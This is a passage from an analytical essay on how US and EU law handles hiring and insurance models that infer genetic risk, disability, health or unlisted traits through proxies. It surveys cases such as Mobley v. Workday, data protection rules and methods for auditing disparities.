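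The definition of genetic information depends on where the information comes from. It covers a person's own genetic tests, those of family members, diseases that have appeared in the family, and requests for genetic services such as counseling. It excludes a person's sex and age. A genetic test is an analysis of DNA, RNA, chromosomes, proteins or metabolites that detects genotypes, mutations or chromosomal changes, even if it reveals nothing about health. In 2015, a federal jury in Georgia awarded more than $2 million to two warehouse workers whose employer had taken their DNA to find out who was leaving feces around the building.

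With a few exceptions, employers may not ask for or buy genetic information. If an employer happens to read in a newspaper obituary that an applicant's father died of Huntington's disease, it has not broken this rule, but it still may not act on the information.

An inference from other data fits this definition poorly. In Prince and Schwarcz's example, members of a Facebook group for BRCA testing are more likely to carry a dangerous variant, but membership is neither a test result nor a record of disease in the family. A claimant could argue that a model's estimate of who carries the variant is "information about" a genetic test, but many of the people it identifies will never have taken one. A claimant has a stronger argument when the model uses relatives' illnesses, because family history is genetic information however the employer processes it.

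The statute also expressly rules out disparate impact claims. Congress required a commission to be set up six years after the act became law to advise on whether to allow them. For learned proxies, this exclusion matters more than any detail of the definition. If an employer's model infers genetic risk without anyone knowing, the employer has not acted because of genetic information, and the claimant can't rely on the model's disparate impact instead.

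The source of the information can therefore decide the case. Suppose several employers turn down the same healthy 35-year-old woman for reasons connected with Huntington's disease:

| Reason for the rejection | Federal protection |
| --- | --- |
| The employer wrongly believes she already has the disease | ADA, as "regarded as" disabled |
| A genetic test shows that she carries the variant | Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act |
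| Her father has the disease | Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act |
| A model predicts from her typing rhythm that she will become seriously ill | Probably none |
| A model marks down visitors to a support group's website, and nobody at the firm knows why | Probably none |

The act does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, where predicting illness is most valuable. Someone whose test shows a high risk of early Alzheimer's has good reason to buy long-term care insurance, but in most states the insurer may ask about the test and refuse to cover her. Insurers say they need to be able to do this because people who know they are at high risk would otherwise buy large policies at ordinary prices, raising costs for everyone else. In 2020, Florida nevertheless banned all three types of insurer from using genetic test results. A ban on using test results does not stop insurers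 from using a model to estimate the same risk from other data.

### What *Mobley v. Workday* has decided about health proxies

The most closely watched case on inferred disability is still at an early stage. Courts have ruled mainly on what the applicants may allege, not on whether their allegations are true.

Mobley has anxiety and depression. He applied unsuccessfully through Workday's platform for a job at Hewlett Packard that matched the one he was already doing there as a contractor. Many employers required him to take a Workday-branded assessment or personality test. His complaint alleged that these tests were likely to reveal mental health disorders or cognitive impairments, that people with depression and anxiety did worse on them, and that Workday's software used the results to screen applicants. It also alleged that the software drew on "pymetrics", which used neuroscience data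 and AI.

Lin had dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 for lack of detail. In July she let the disability claim proceed because the new complaint described a specific practice and plausibly linked it to his rejections. She also held that a software vendor can be liable as an employer's "agent" if employers have given it the job of rejecting candidates. A company that makes spreadsheets would not be liable merely because an employer used one to filter out older applicants. According to *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), by the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, the EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley but had never brought its own suit over an employer's use of AI.

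Jill Hughes, who joined the case later, is a cancer survivor with asthma. Personality tests don't help her explain how software could have put her at a disadvantage, because nobody expects them to reveal asthma. The trade publication HR Dive (2026) reported that Lin dismissed Hughes's disability claim on March 6, 2026, because the complaint contained "no factual allegations" about how Workday's products discriminated against people with physical disabilities. Lin gave Hughes permission to try again. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Bussing doubted that screening tools could detect cancer or asthma from a job application, but expected similar claims to succeed on other facts.

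The new complaint, filed on March 27, alleged that hiring algorithms can detect gaps in employment, medical leave and patterns that suggest treatment and recovery, all of which often accompany conditions such as cancer and asthma. Workday asked the court to remove these allegations.

On June 22, Lin refused to dismiss a claim about "proxy indicators" of disability. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the ruling correctly but could easily give the impression that Lin had approved the theory. Maatman, Brown and Underwood give her reasoning, with page references, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Workday had argued that Hughes was not allowed to add a new theory of proxy discrimination, and Lin held that the additions were within the permission she had given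 in March. On *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the lawyers' firm, Duane Morris, Underwood notes that Workday did not argue that the allegations were insufficient.

Another plaintiff had added a claim that the software discriminated against Asian Americans. In the same order, Lin dismissed it because the plaintiff lacked permission to add it, without considering whether it was plausible. So the June ruling lets Hughes's claim go forward but does not establish that an employment gap can be a proxy for disability under the ADA.

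An example shows what would be at stake if a court did reach that question. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 100 of them have had a serious illness that counts as a disability. Forty of those 100 have a long gap in their work history, as do 135 of the other 900. A tool that rejects everyone with a gap rejects 175 people, of whom only 23 percent have had a serious illness. Courts that require a close fit between proxy and trait, as in *Schmitt*, would probably find that link too loose. But the tool rejects 40 percent of the people with a history of serious illness and 15 percent of everyone else, and the screen-out rule is concerned with that difference. The court would then have to decide whether rejecting people with gaps is a business necessity.

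Hughes would first have to prove that Workday's software uses gaps or leave, and that she missed out on jobs because of them. Workday denies the claims and told Reuters that its technology "looks only at job qualifications". This leaves some doubt, because employers judge experience partly by the dates on a résumé, and those dates also reveal gaps. A judge found Workday's bias-testing data to be privileged, so the plaintiffs cannot see it.

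The latest reported ruling, in July 2026, concerned age rather than disability. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that Lin refused to let Workday appeal early against her decision that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims for age discrimination.

### The EEOC's withdrawn guidance and California's rules

For a time, the EEOC offered employers guidance on how the ADA applied to tools like the hiring game. In that guidance, issued in May 2022, it warned that an employer could violate the act by using software that screened out a disabled person who could do the job or that made a forbidden medical inquiry, or by failing to offer an accommodation. In one example, an employer requires a score of 90 percent on a memory game. A blind applicant may have an excellent memory but can't play the game.

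In the guidance, the EEOC also warned employers not to rely on vendors' claims that a tool was "bias-free". A vendor can compare average scores by race or sex, but disabilities vary so much from person to person that a similar comparison may miss someone the tool screens out. The EEOC said that a personality test question about optimism is not a medical inquiry, but that an employer that rejects someone for a pessimistic answer may be screening out a person with depression.

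The EEOC removed the guidance from its website in January 2025, after the change of administration. The guidance was never binding, and the statute still contains the screen-out rule and the limits on medical examinations. But the removal took away a plain, official explanation of how both apply to software, which employers could consult and applicants could cite in a complaint.

California's Civil Rights Council has since gone further, adopting rules on automated employment decisions that took effect on October 1, 2025. Under the rules, a system that measures an applicant's reaction time, dexterity or similar abilities may discriminate against people with certain disabilities, and the employer may need to offer an accommodation. A test, question or puzzle game that elicits information about a disability may also be an unlawful medical inquiry. The rules define a proxy as a characteristic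 or category "closely correlated" with a protected trait, which is looser than the near-deterministic link that European courts require. Evidence that an employer did or did not test its system for bias is relevant in a dispute.

California's underlying law is also broader than the ADA. A condition only has to limit a major life activity, not substantially limit it. The law also protects people whom an employer treats as having a condition that is not disabling now but may become so, and people with inherited characteristics linked to disease. Shell might still lose in California, because he had no disease that could get worse and the state's courts have also required obesity to have a physiological cause to count as a disability. Someone with an early, symptomless illness would have a much stronger case.

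These protections may apply outside California. In her June ruling, Lin allowed claims under California law from people who neither lived nor applied for jobs in the state, because Workday allegedly designed its tools and ran the screening from its California headquarters. If that ruling stands, an applicant in Ohio rejected by a California vendor's game could rely on California's definition of disability. She would still have to find out that the game had measured her reaction times, because the 2025 rules do not require employers to tell applicants what an automated test records.

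## Groups that no law lists, and rules against the inference itself

The hiring game may also reject applicants who have no medical condition. Suppose its model marks down people who look at every shape twice before clicking. That habit is part of a cognitive style, a person's usual way of paying attention and making decisions. People with this style are healthy, and the employer has no reason to think otherwise, so disability law does not protect them. An applicant whose memory has begun to slip, but not enough to substantially limit a major life activity, may not have much more protection.

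Models can sort people by many traits that no anti-discrimination law lists, including mood, attention span and inferred personality. Lawmakers could respond by extending anti-discrimination law to more groups or by restricting what firms may infer about anyone.

### Algorithmic groups

*The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) uses the term "algorithmic groups" for groups that AI systems create or use but anti-discrimination law does not protect. Some have ordinary names, such as dog owners, video gamers, gamblers and sad teenagers. Others consist of people whose mouse movements or web traffic fit a pattern that nobody can describe in words. Wachter leaves out groups that correlate with a protected one, because a claimant can treat those as proxies for the protected group.

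Dutch car insurers charged customers more if their apartment number included a letter, such as 4A, according to *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022). Boston helped develop Street Bump, an app that used data from residents' smartphones to find areas that needed repairs. Poorer residents were less likely to own a suitable phone, so the repairs would have gone mainly to richer neighborhoods, as *Discrimination Revised* (Nardocci, 2026) explains. The main federal anti-discrimination statutes in the United States do not list poverty, although the Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects income from public assistance.

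The line between protected and unprotected groups is less clear in practice. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that in many countries, higher prices for poor people also harm people with certain skin colors, because poverty and skin color often correlate. A claimant who can show such an overlap may have an ordinary disparate impact claim, but cases where nobody can find an overlap are harder.

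### Closed lists

The US statutes and the EU's equality directives have closed lists, to which courts cannot add new traits. Suppose 20 percent of applicants double-check, and that this share is the same for every race, sex and age group. The game passes 20 percent of the people who double-check and 55 percent of everyone else. Every protected group then has the same pass rate:

0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 55% = 48%

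Swisher explains that disparate impact doctrine measures disparities only against traits listed in a statute. A US court would therefore find no disparity, even though people who double-check pass little more than a third as often as other applicants.

The EU's four main equality directives, which member states have to turn into national law, also apply to private firms:

| Directive | Traits it lists | Where it applies |
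| --- | --- | --- |
| Racial Equality Directive (2000) | Racial or ethnic origin | Employment and many other areas |
| Employment Equality Directive (2000) | Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Employment |
| Gender Goods and Services Directive (2004) | Sex | Goods and services |
| Recast Directive (2006) | Sex | Employment |

These lists leave gaps even for familiar traits. The directives forbid age discrimination in employment but leave age discrimination in lending to national law.

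The Court of Justice of the European Union has repeatedly refused to add traits to the directives. In *Chacón Navas* (2006), it held that sickness is not a protected trait and does not automatically count as a disability. It ruled similarly on obesity in *Kaltoft* (2014), holding that obesity is covered only if its effects on a person's working life amount to a disability. In *Coleman* (2008), a mother won protection against discrimination over her child's disability, but only because the directives already covered disability.

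*Parris* (2016) matters for predictive models because these models routinely combine traits. David Parris's pension scheme paid a survivor's pension to a member's partner only if the couple had married or formed a civil partnership before the member turned 60. Parris, who is gay, could not meet this condition because the law did not recognize civil partnerships in time. The Court found no discrimination by age alone or by sexual orientation alone, and refused to recognize a new category that combined the two. Similarly, a model that lowered scores only for older women could leave the overall pass rates for women and for older people close to normal.

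Wachter concludes from these cases that the Court is unlikely to protect video gamers or dog owners, let alone groups that nobody can describe. Claims of direct discrimination are no easier, because Nardocci argues that they require explicit reliance on a listed trait, which AI systems seldom show. Her view is a little too strict, since *Dekker* allowed such a claim for a criterion inseparable from a listed trait. But that exception would not cover a cognitive style, which can be separated from every listed trait.

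### Open lists

Other laws give examples of protected traits and let courts add more. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights lists sex, race, religion and several other grounds, then ends with "or other status". In *I.B. v. Greece* (2013), a private employer had dismissed a worker with HIV because his colleagues demanded it. Article 14 does not mention HIV or health, but the European Court of Human Rights held that Greece had violated the Convention because its courts had failed to protect him.

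Article 14 applies only in connection with another Convention right, such as respect for private life, and claimants must bring their case against a state. A job applicant rejected by the hiring game would have to argue that the state had failed to protect her private life against the employer. Losing one job opportunity would probably not affect her private life seriously enough to support that claim.

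Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights also has an open-ended list of protected traits, and Article 20 declares everyone equal before the law without listing any. But the Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law. In *Kaltoft*, the Court of Justice held that the Charter did not cover a dismissal for obesity, because no EU law dealt with that subject. The directives' closed lists can therefore limit when the Charter's open-ended list applies.

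Canada's constitution lets courts add "analogous grounds" to the traits it lists. In *Corbiere* (1999), the Supreme Court looked for characteristics that people cannot change, or can change only with unacceptable harm to their identity. A lifelong cognitive style might meet that description. The constitutional guarantee binds governments rather than private employers, but courts can use it to add traits to a statute that has a fixed list. After a college in Alberta dismissed Delwin Vriend for being gay, the Supreme Court held in 1998 that the province had violated the constitution by leaving sexual orientation out of its human rights act. The court ordered that the act be read as if it included sexual orientation.

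| Law | Type of list | What it offers someone rejected for double-checking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US employment statutes | Closed | Nothing, unless the habit tracks a listed trait |
| EU employment directives | Closed | Nothing, unless the habit tracks a listed trait |
| European Convention, Article 14 | Open | A difficult claim against the state |
| EU Charter, Article 21 | Open | Probably nothing, because no EU law covers the trait |
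| Canadian constitution | Listed and analogous grounds | A possible claim against a public employer, or a challenge to a statute that omits the trait |

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius recommend that national legislators adopt a general ban on discrimination with an open-ended list of protected grounds, which people could use directly against both companies and public authorities. The applicant would not have to connect double-checking with sex, race or disability. The employer would have to justify the game under the kind of proportionality test that already applies to indirect discrimination. Courts would demand stronger reasons when a criterion resembled a listed trait, for instance because it reflected a similar prejudice. Over time, they could come to treat poverty as a suspect ground.

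The proposal also covers people whom a model misjudges. If people who double-check usually perform worse but this applicant would perform well, she could object that the employer had treated unlike cases alike. The employer could reply that every selection method makes some mistakes. A court would have to decide how many are acceptable.

An open list makes the law less predictable for firms, and courts may have to hear trivial disputes, such as complaints about slightly different taxes on different types of car. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius accept these drawbacks because a closed list is easy to get around. They would not write a separate equality law for AI or just add more traits to the closed lists, since a model could always sort people by something not on the list.

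### Wachter's theory of artificial immutability

It is not obvious that the law should protect an applicant who double-checks. Wachter concedes that algorithmic groups usually fail the tests that scholars use to explain why the law protects race or sex. Most have no history of oppression and no shared identity, and a model's decisions do not come from a belief that their members are inferior. Anti-discrimination law also does not give people a general right to a rational decision.

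Wachter argues that these groups deserve protection because their members suffer the same harm. In her view, the law protects people's access to things such as education, work, housing and credit so that they can pursue their own goals. People can plan for a decision if its criteria are stable, transparent, ethically acceptable and linked to the decision by evidence or at least intuition. For example, students can study harder if they know that a university selects by grades, but applicants can't prepare for a model that counts their second glances without their knowledge.

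The result for her is much the same as if the employer had selected by a trait fixed at birth. Wachter calls this "artificial immutability" and identifies five sources of it, all of which could apply to the hiring game:

| Source | In the hiring game |
| --- | --- |
| Opacity | Applicants do not know what the software records or how it sets the cut-off |
| Vagueness | The employer says that "style of play" matters, but not which style or how much |
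| Instability | The vendor retrains the model, and a style that passed in March fails in June |
| Involuntary or invisible data | Applicants do not consciously control how much their reaction times vary |
| No social concept | No word exists for the people whose mouse paths the model marks down |

Disclosure would remove some of these obstacles, but Wachter doubts it would solve the problem. A person who learns that an interview tool tracks eye movements still can't choose how her eyes move. Wachter therefore wants the law to pay more attention to whether people can control what they are judged on.

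Swisher gives another reason to take new groups seriously, based on the philosopher Ian Hacking's idea that classifying people can change them. A lender that classes someone as a high-risk borrower charges her more interest, which makes her more likely to fall behind. A group with no history of disadvantage could acquire one this way, especially if many firms used the same score.

### Is arbitrary sorting discrimination?

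One reply to Wachter is that a criterion can be silly without being discriminatory. An employer who hires only people who enjoy puns mainly harms itself by missing good workers, and it owes applicants no general duty to pursue its own interests efficiently. On a common understanding of discrimination, a group has to face systematic disadvantage in many parts of life, as people do because of race or sex. There is little evidence so far that algorithmic groups face such disadvantage.

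This reply is strong for a single employer and much weaker for a vendor that supplies many. Suppose ten employers each use a different game, and each game wrongly rejects 20 percent of qualified applicants. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given qualified person is 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million. If all ten use the same game and cut-off, the chance is one in five, even though the average qualified applicant still gets two wrongful rejections.

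That harm does not depend on belonging to a group, so it is a better reason for varying how employers select applicants than for adding traits to the protected list. Employers could use different models from one another, or choose at random among applicants near the cut-off. Both measures would help people who double-check, without a court having to decide whether they are a protected class.

Another objection is that the class would have no limits. A game that recorded only 20 yes-or-no features of each person's play could sort players into 2²⁰ groups, more than a million. Every rejected applicant would belong to at least one group that the model scores low. Many human judgments would qualify too, because an interviewer's feeling that a candidate would not "fit in" is also opaque, vague and unstable.

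Wachter's partial answer is that artificial immutability does not settle whether a criterion is acceptable. An airline may test pilots' eyesight, although nobody chooses their eyesight. Courts would have to decide case by case whether the employer had a good enough reason. But the theory then depends almost entirely on justification, which brings it close to a general duty to give applicants good reasons. Wachter describes existing selection criteria as a compromise between applicants' need to plan and employers' wish to use their own judgment. She says less about why this compromise permits decisions based on an interviewer's hunch but not on a model's prediction.

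Courts could more easily apply a narrower version that covers only signals that applicants neither know about nor control, such as variation in reaction time. This would exclude most interviews and exams, but it would also cover far fewer of the groups that concern Wachter. Dog owners, for example, would not be covered, because they know that they have a dog.

### Allowing only approved factors

Anti-discrimination law normally permits any factor that it does not forbid. To protect unlisted groups without defining them, Prince and Schwarcz suggest reversing this rule in some sectors, so that a firm could use only the factors that lawmakers or regulators have approved.

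Health insurance already works like this. Under the Affordable Care Act, insurers can set premiums by only four factors: the number of people covered, where they live, their age and whether they smoke. An insurer has little use for a model that could predict illness from gym membership, diet or medical debt, because it may not price by any of them. The rule protects people who only shop like someone with a disease as much as it protects people with a recognized disease.

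California's system for car insurance is more flexible. Under Proposition 103, which voters approved in 1988, insurers can use a customer's driving record, mileage and years of driving experience, along with other factors that the state's insurance commissioner accepts as substantially related to risk. The commissioner has since added vehicle type, completion of a driving course and marital status, even though other anti-discrimination laws treat marital status as a protected trait.

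The main drawback is lower accuracy. Prince and Schwarcz acknowledge that so few variables make AI almost useless compared with ordinary statistics. Some health insurers' costs rose faster than their revenue, which raised premiums for everyone. Insurers also have an incentive to select customers in other ways, such as designing benefits that deter sick people. One held a square-dancing event to attract healthy older customers.

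Prince and Schwarcz doubt that the model suits most loans, housing or jobs. Lawmakers intended both types of insurance to be compulsory for a large pool of people, so healthy people and careful drivers could not easily leave when prices stopped reflecting their low risk, whereas no employer has to hire everyone. A regulator would also struggle to list acceptable factors for thousands of jobs, and an approved factor can still exclude a protected group, as the diploma in *Griggs* did. A narrower rule might work for particular kinds of data, such as one that lets employers score the number of correct clicks in a game but not the path of the mouse between them.

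### Europe's rules on sensitive data

Data protection law restricts the inference itself, whether or not the person belongs to a disadvantaged group. Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has prohibited processing certain "special categories" of personal data, with exceptions. As Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius set out, the categories are data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership; genetic data; biometric data used to identify someone; and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Age and sex are not on the list, and neither are mood, personality or cognitive style unless they amount to information about health.

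Three rulings by the Court of Justice have extended the prohibition to data that reveal these things only indirectly. The first concerned a Lithuanian law that required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. A state commission published the declarations online, and they could name the person's spouse or partner. The Court held in 2022 (case C-184/20) that publishing the name amounted to processing sensitive data, because readers could deduce the person's sexual orientation from it. Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* summarizes the test as whether data are "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information".

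*CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data*, by the law firm Van Bael & Bellis, concludes that in machine learning, deleting the sensitive fields from a database may not be enough, and a company also needs to check whether its system uses proxies or inferences.

*Meta v. Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023) concerned Facebook's owner linking users' accounts to their visits to other websites and apps, which could include dating apps or sites about health. The Court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company wants sensitive information. An employer using learned proxies therefore could not defend itself by saying that it was only looking for good workers. The 980 healthy people wrongly flagged in the earlier detector example would also be protected, without having to show that anyone regarded them as disabled.

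The third case, C-21/23, began when one German pharmacist sued to stop another from selling pharmacy-only, non-prescription medicines through Amazon. Advocate General Szpunar, who advised the Court, thought that customers' orders were not health data if they allowed "only hypothetical or imprecise conclusions", as Fratini (2024) reports. Customers often buy medicine for someone else, but the Court ruled in October 2024 that the orders were health data even though they reveal a customer's health only with some probability. According to Bird & Bird's *Feeling unwell after the CJEU's Lindenapotheke decision*, the Court also allowed national laws that let competitors sue over breaches of data protection law, so enforcement need not depend on customers or regulators.

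The Court has not said how probable a conclusion must be for data to count as revealing it. In the detector example, a flag makes the cognitive condition seven times as likely, but six out of seven flags are still wrong. If that is enough, a large share of ordinary records would also reveal health, including many of the bank transactions that Trendl and colleagues studied. If it is not, most of the weak signals that models combine fall outside the prohibition until a model combines them.

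In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the digital omnibus. A leaked draft would have limited most special categories to data that reveal a sensitive trait directly, which would have undone much of the three rulings. The Commission dropped that change from its formal proposal but kept a new exception for sensitive data that remain in an AI system or its training data despite the developer's efforts to avoid them. The developer would have to remove any such data it found or, if removal took disproportionate effort, prevent the system from using them to produce outputs. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve these amendments.

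### The AI Act's two bans

The EU's AI Act has prohibited two kinds of inference since February 2025. The first ban covers AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The act defines biometric data broadly enough to include behavior. The Commission's guidelines treat how a person types as biometric data but what they write as ordinary text. They also extend the ban to job applicants. An employer is therefore not allowed to use the hiring game to detect frustration from mouse movements. The act does not count tiredness or pain as emotions, and a habit of double-checking is not an emotion either.

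The second ban covers systems that use biometric data to categorize individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. This list leaves out health, disability, age and sex. A firm that screened recordings of applicants' voices for early Parkinson's disease would not breach this ban, although it would probably breach the GDPR. The omission matters because the evidence that models can infer health, age and sex from body signals is much stronger than the evidence that they can infer political opinions.

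### Health and neural data in US states

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. The closest state law on inferred health is Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023. It covers information that identifies a consumer's "past, present, or future physical or mental health status". The definition includes information that a business derives from nonhealth data to link someone with a health condition, and mentions "proxy, derivative, inferred, or emergent data".

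The state attorney general's guidance gives the example of a shop that estimates from a customer's purchases whether she is pregnant. A record of toiletry purchases is not health data by itself, but the shop's pregnancy score is. The act also includes future health, so it covers predictions like the one BNSF made about Ronald Shell, which the Americans with Disabilities Act does not cover.

But the act would not have helped Shell, because its definition of a consumer excludes people acting in an employment context. It also exempts information covered by federal financial privacy law, which includes much of what banks hold. The act is strongest against apps, shops and advertisers, and consumers can sue under it.

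Several states have passed laws on neural data, which generally means information from measuring the activity of the nervous system. Their definitions differ in ways that decide whether an inference counts:

- **Colorado** (2024) covers the brain and the rest of the nervous system, but only if a firm uses the data to identify someone.
- **California** (2024) covers the same activity but excludes anything "inferred from nonneural information".
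- **Montana** (2025) excludes the physical effects of neural activity, such as movement, breathing rate and changes in the pupils.
- **Connecticut** (2025) covers only the central nervous system.

These laws mainly concern headsets and other devices that record brain signals. The hiring game records clicks, which depend on the nervous system but don't measure it directly. The California and Montana definitions plainly exclude information obtained from the game, even if a model could infer as much about a person's attention from mouse movements as from headset data.

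California's general privacy law is more useful to a rejected applicant. It covers job applicants at larger businesses and treats inferences as personal information if a business uses them to build a profile of someone, which can include their intelligence, abilities and aptitudes. An applicant can ask the business for those inferences and may learn that it rated her attention as poor, but the privacy law does not prohibit the business from rejecting her for that reason.

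### Consent and inferences that stay inside the model

Consent can lift many of these restrictions. The GDPR lets firms process sensitive data with a person's explicit consent, and Washington's act lets them collect health data with consent. European regulators doubt that employees can consent freely, because they may lose their jobs if they refuse. Job applicants are in a similar position. The AI Act's two bans have no exception for consent.

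Consent also does little to protect people when a model learns from other people's data. Volunteers with a cognitive condition could agree to play the game and report their diagnosis. A vendor could use their data to learn which patterns of play go with the condition, then look for those patterns in applicants who never disclosed anything about their health.

The other weakness is that a model can use a trait without reporting it. Suppose a number inside the game's model rises when someone plays like a person with the condition, and this lowers the final score. The vendor does not know what the number represents, and the employer sees only a score of 62 out of 100.

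| Rule | Can it cover inferences from ordinary data? | Does consent lift the restriction? | Does it cover this hidden number? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR special categories | Yes | Yes, if explicit | Uncertain |
| AI Act ban on emotion recognition | Only from biometric data | No | No, because the condition is not an emotion |
| AI Act ban on biometric categorization | Only from biometric data | No | No, because health is not listed |
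| Washington's health data act | Yes | Yes | Probably not, and it excludes employment |
| California's neural data rule | No | People can ask a firm to limit some uses | No |

A claimant's best argument is under the GDPR, because the Court of Justice has held that a company's purpose is irrelevant. She could say that the recording of her play is itself health data, since an expert could deduce her condition from it. The employer would answer that nobody made that deduction and that a score of 62 reveals nothing about her health. All three rulings concerned information from which a person could draw the sensitive conclusion, such as a partner's name, a visit to a website or an order for medicine, so they do not settle whether a number that no one can interpret reveals anything.

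A regulator would first have to show that the number correlates with the condition and that the score depends on the number. That usually requires data on which players have the condition, which is the same sensitive information that these laws restrict. The AI Act lets developers process such data to a limited extent to test for bias.

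## Measuring whether a decision relies on a proxy

An auditor who has a model's inputs and outputs can look for a learned proxy in four steps. The auditor works out who has the protected trait, measures the disparity in outcomes, tests whether the inputs reveal the trait (proxy capacity), and tests whether the decisions depend on the information in the inputs that reveals it (proxy use). Errors in working out who has the trait carry over into the other three steps.

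### Labeling people by trait

The simplest way to find out someone's race or disability is to ask, but many people don't answer. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 3.4 million job applicants, of whom only 40.2 percent had stated their race. US credit rules also generally bar lenders from asking applicants their race, except for mortgages.

Auditors often estimate race from names and addresses instead. A widely used method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines two pieces of evidence, usually taken from census data:

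P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose 40 percent of people with a certain surname are Black and 60 percent are white. Someone with this surname lives in a district that is home to one in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and one in 100,000 of its white residents. A Black person is ten times as likely as a white person to live there, so the odds that this person is Black rise from 40:60 to 400:60, and the method gives a probability of 87 percent.

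Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, checked a version that also uses first names against the self-reported race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters:

| Self-reported race | Share of the group labeled correctly | Share of people with that label who belong to the group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White | 91% | 86% |
| Black | 65% | 74% |
| Hispanic | 79% | 74% |
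| Asian | 57% | 67% |

The method labeled 32 percent of Black voters in North Carolina as white. Such errors can make a disparity look smaller by mixing the groups. Suppose 30 percent of Black applicants and 50 percent of everyone else pass the hiring game, a ratio of 0.60. With the North Carolina error rates, the measured pass rates would be about 35 and 48 percent, a ratio of 0.74.

That calculation assumes that the errors are unrelated to the outcome, but they often are related. When Xin and colleagues matched the voters to average car insurance prices for their ZIP code, age and sex, prices were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for white voters. With estimated race, the gap was $3.42, although errors unrelated to price would have shrunk it to $1.71. The method estimates race partly from addresses, so its errors vary by neighborhood, as do insurance prices.

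Neither approach works well for an undiagnosed condition. People can't report a condition they don't know they have, and a name and address reveal almost nothing about how someone's attention works. In the earlier audit of the hiring game, 4 of 20 applicants with the cognitive condition passed, compared with 490 of the other 980. If half of the 20 had no diagnosis, the auditor would count them in the wrong group. The measured gap in pass rates would hardly change, because ten people make little difference among 990. But the gap would equal only 1.9 standard errors instead of 2.7, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

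A vendor could get better labels by recruiting volunteers, giving them a clinical assessment and having them play the game. This also avoids asking applicants about disabilities before a job offer, which the Americans with Disabilities Act forbids US employers to do. But volunteers who already have a diagnosis may have more severe symptoms than people without one, or may take medication that changes how they play.

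Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, makes an exception to the ban on processing health data. Developers of high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, may process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, such as synthetic or anonymized data, would not be good enough. They must restrict access to the data, not pass them on, and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The exception does not require applicants to supply a diagnosis.

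### Measuring the disparity

Once the auditor has labels, they compare pass rates between groups, as in a disparate impact case. A gap that is not statistically significant is not evidence of fairness, though it is commonly mistaken for it. Suppose 200 people from each of two groups play the game, and 50 percent of one group and 46 percent of the other pass. The measured gap is 4 points, but its 90 percent confidence interval runs from about −4 to 12 points, so the true gap could be zero or three times the measured one.

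*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) recommends setting a tolerance in advance and allowing three verdicts. A model passes if the whole interval lies within the tolerance, fails if the whole interval lies outside it, and otherwise gets a verdict of insufficient information. With a tolerance of five points, the game in this example would get the third verdict. This puts the burden on the firm to collect enough data to show that any gap is small.

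The result also depends on which decisions the auditor combines. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs, and each job uses a different model. One model passes 30 percent of the Black applicants and 50 percent of the white applicants, and the other does the reverse. The combined pass rate is 40 percent for both groups, so an audit of the combined data shows no disparity.

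Bommasani and colleagues found a less extreme version of this pattern in the records of pymetrics, a vendor also named in Derek Mobley's complaint against Workday. Its product resembles the hiring game. Applicants play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model then recommends or does not recommend each applicant.

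The records covered about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants, 53.3 percent of Asian applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The Asian and Black rates were about 91 and 90 percent of the white rate, above the four-fifths threshold. The team also tested each position separately and counted it as having adverse impact if the ratio was below four-fifths and the gap was statistically significant.

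| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratio to the white rate, all positions combined | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group who applied to at least one of them | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most-selected group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

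These figures already correct for false alarms from testing hundreds of positions. Without the correction, 17.6 percent of positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants. The team could test only positions with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race, so it probably missed some positions with adverse impact.

The disparities arose even though pymetrics tries to remove them from each model before use, possibly because applicants for a particular job differ from the people pymetrics uses for its checks. The bias audits that New York City requires for hiring algorithms may not detect such disparities, because the example in the city's official guidance seems to merge data from several employers.

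The study does not establish that any employer broke the law. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they could not rule out a business justification for the models or tell whether a less discriminatory model was available. They also did not test which parts of the games caused the gaps; that would take the next two steps.

### Testing whether the inputs reveal the trait

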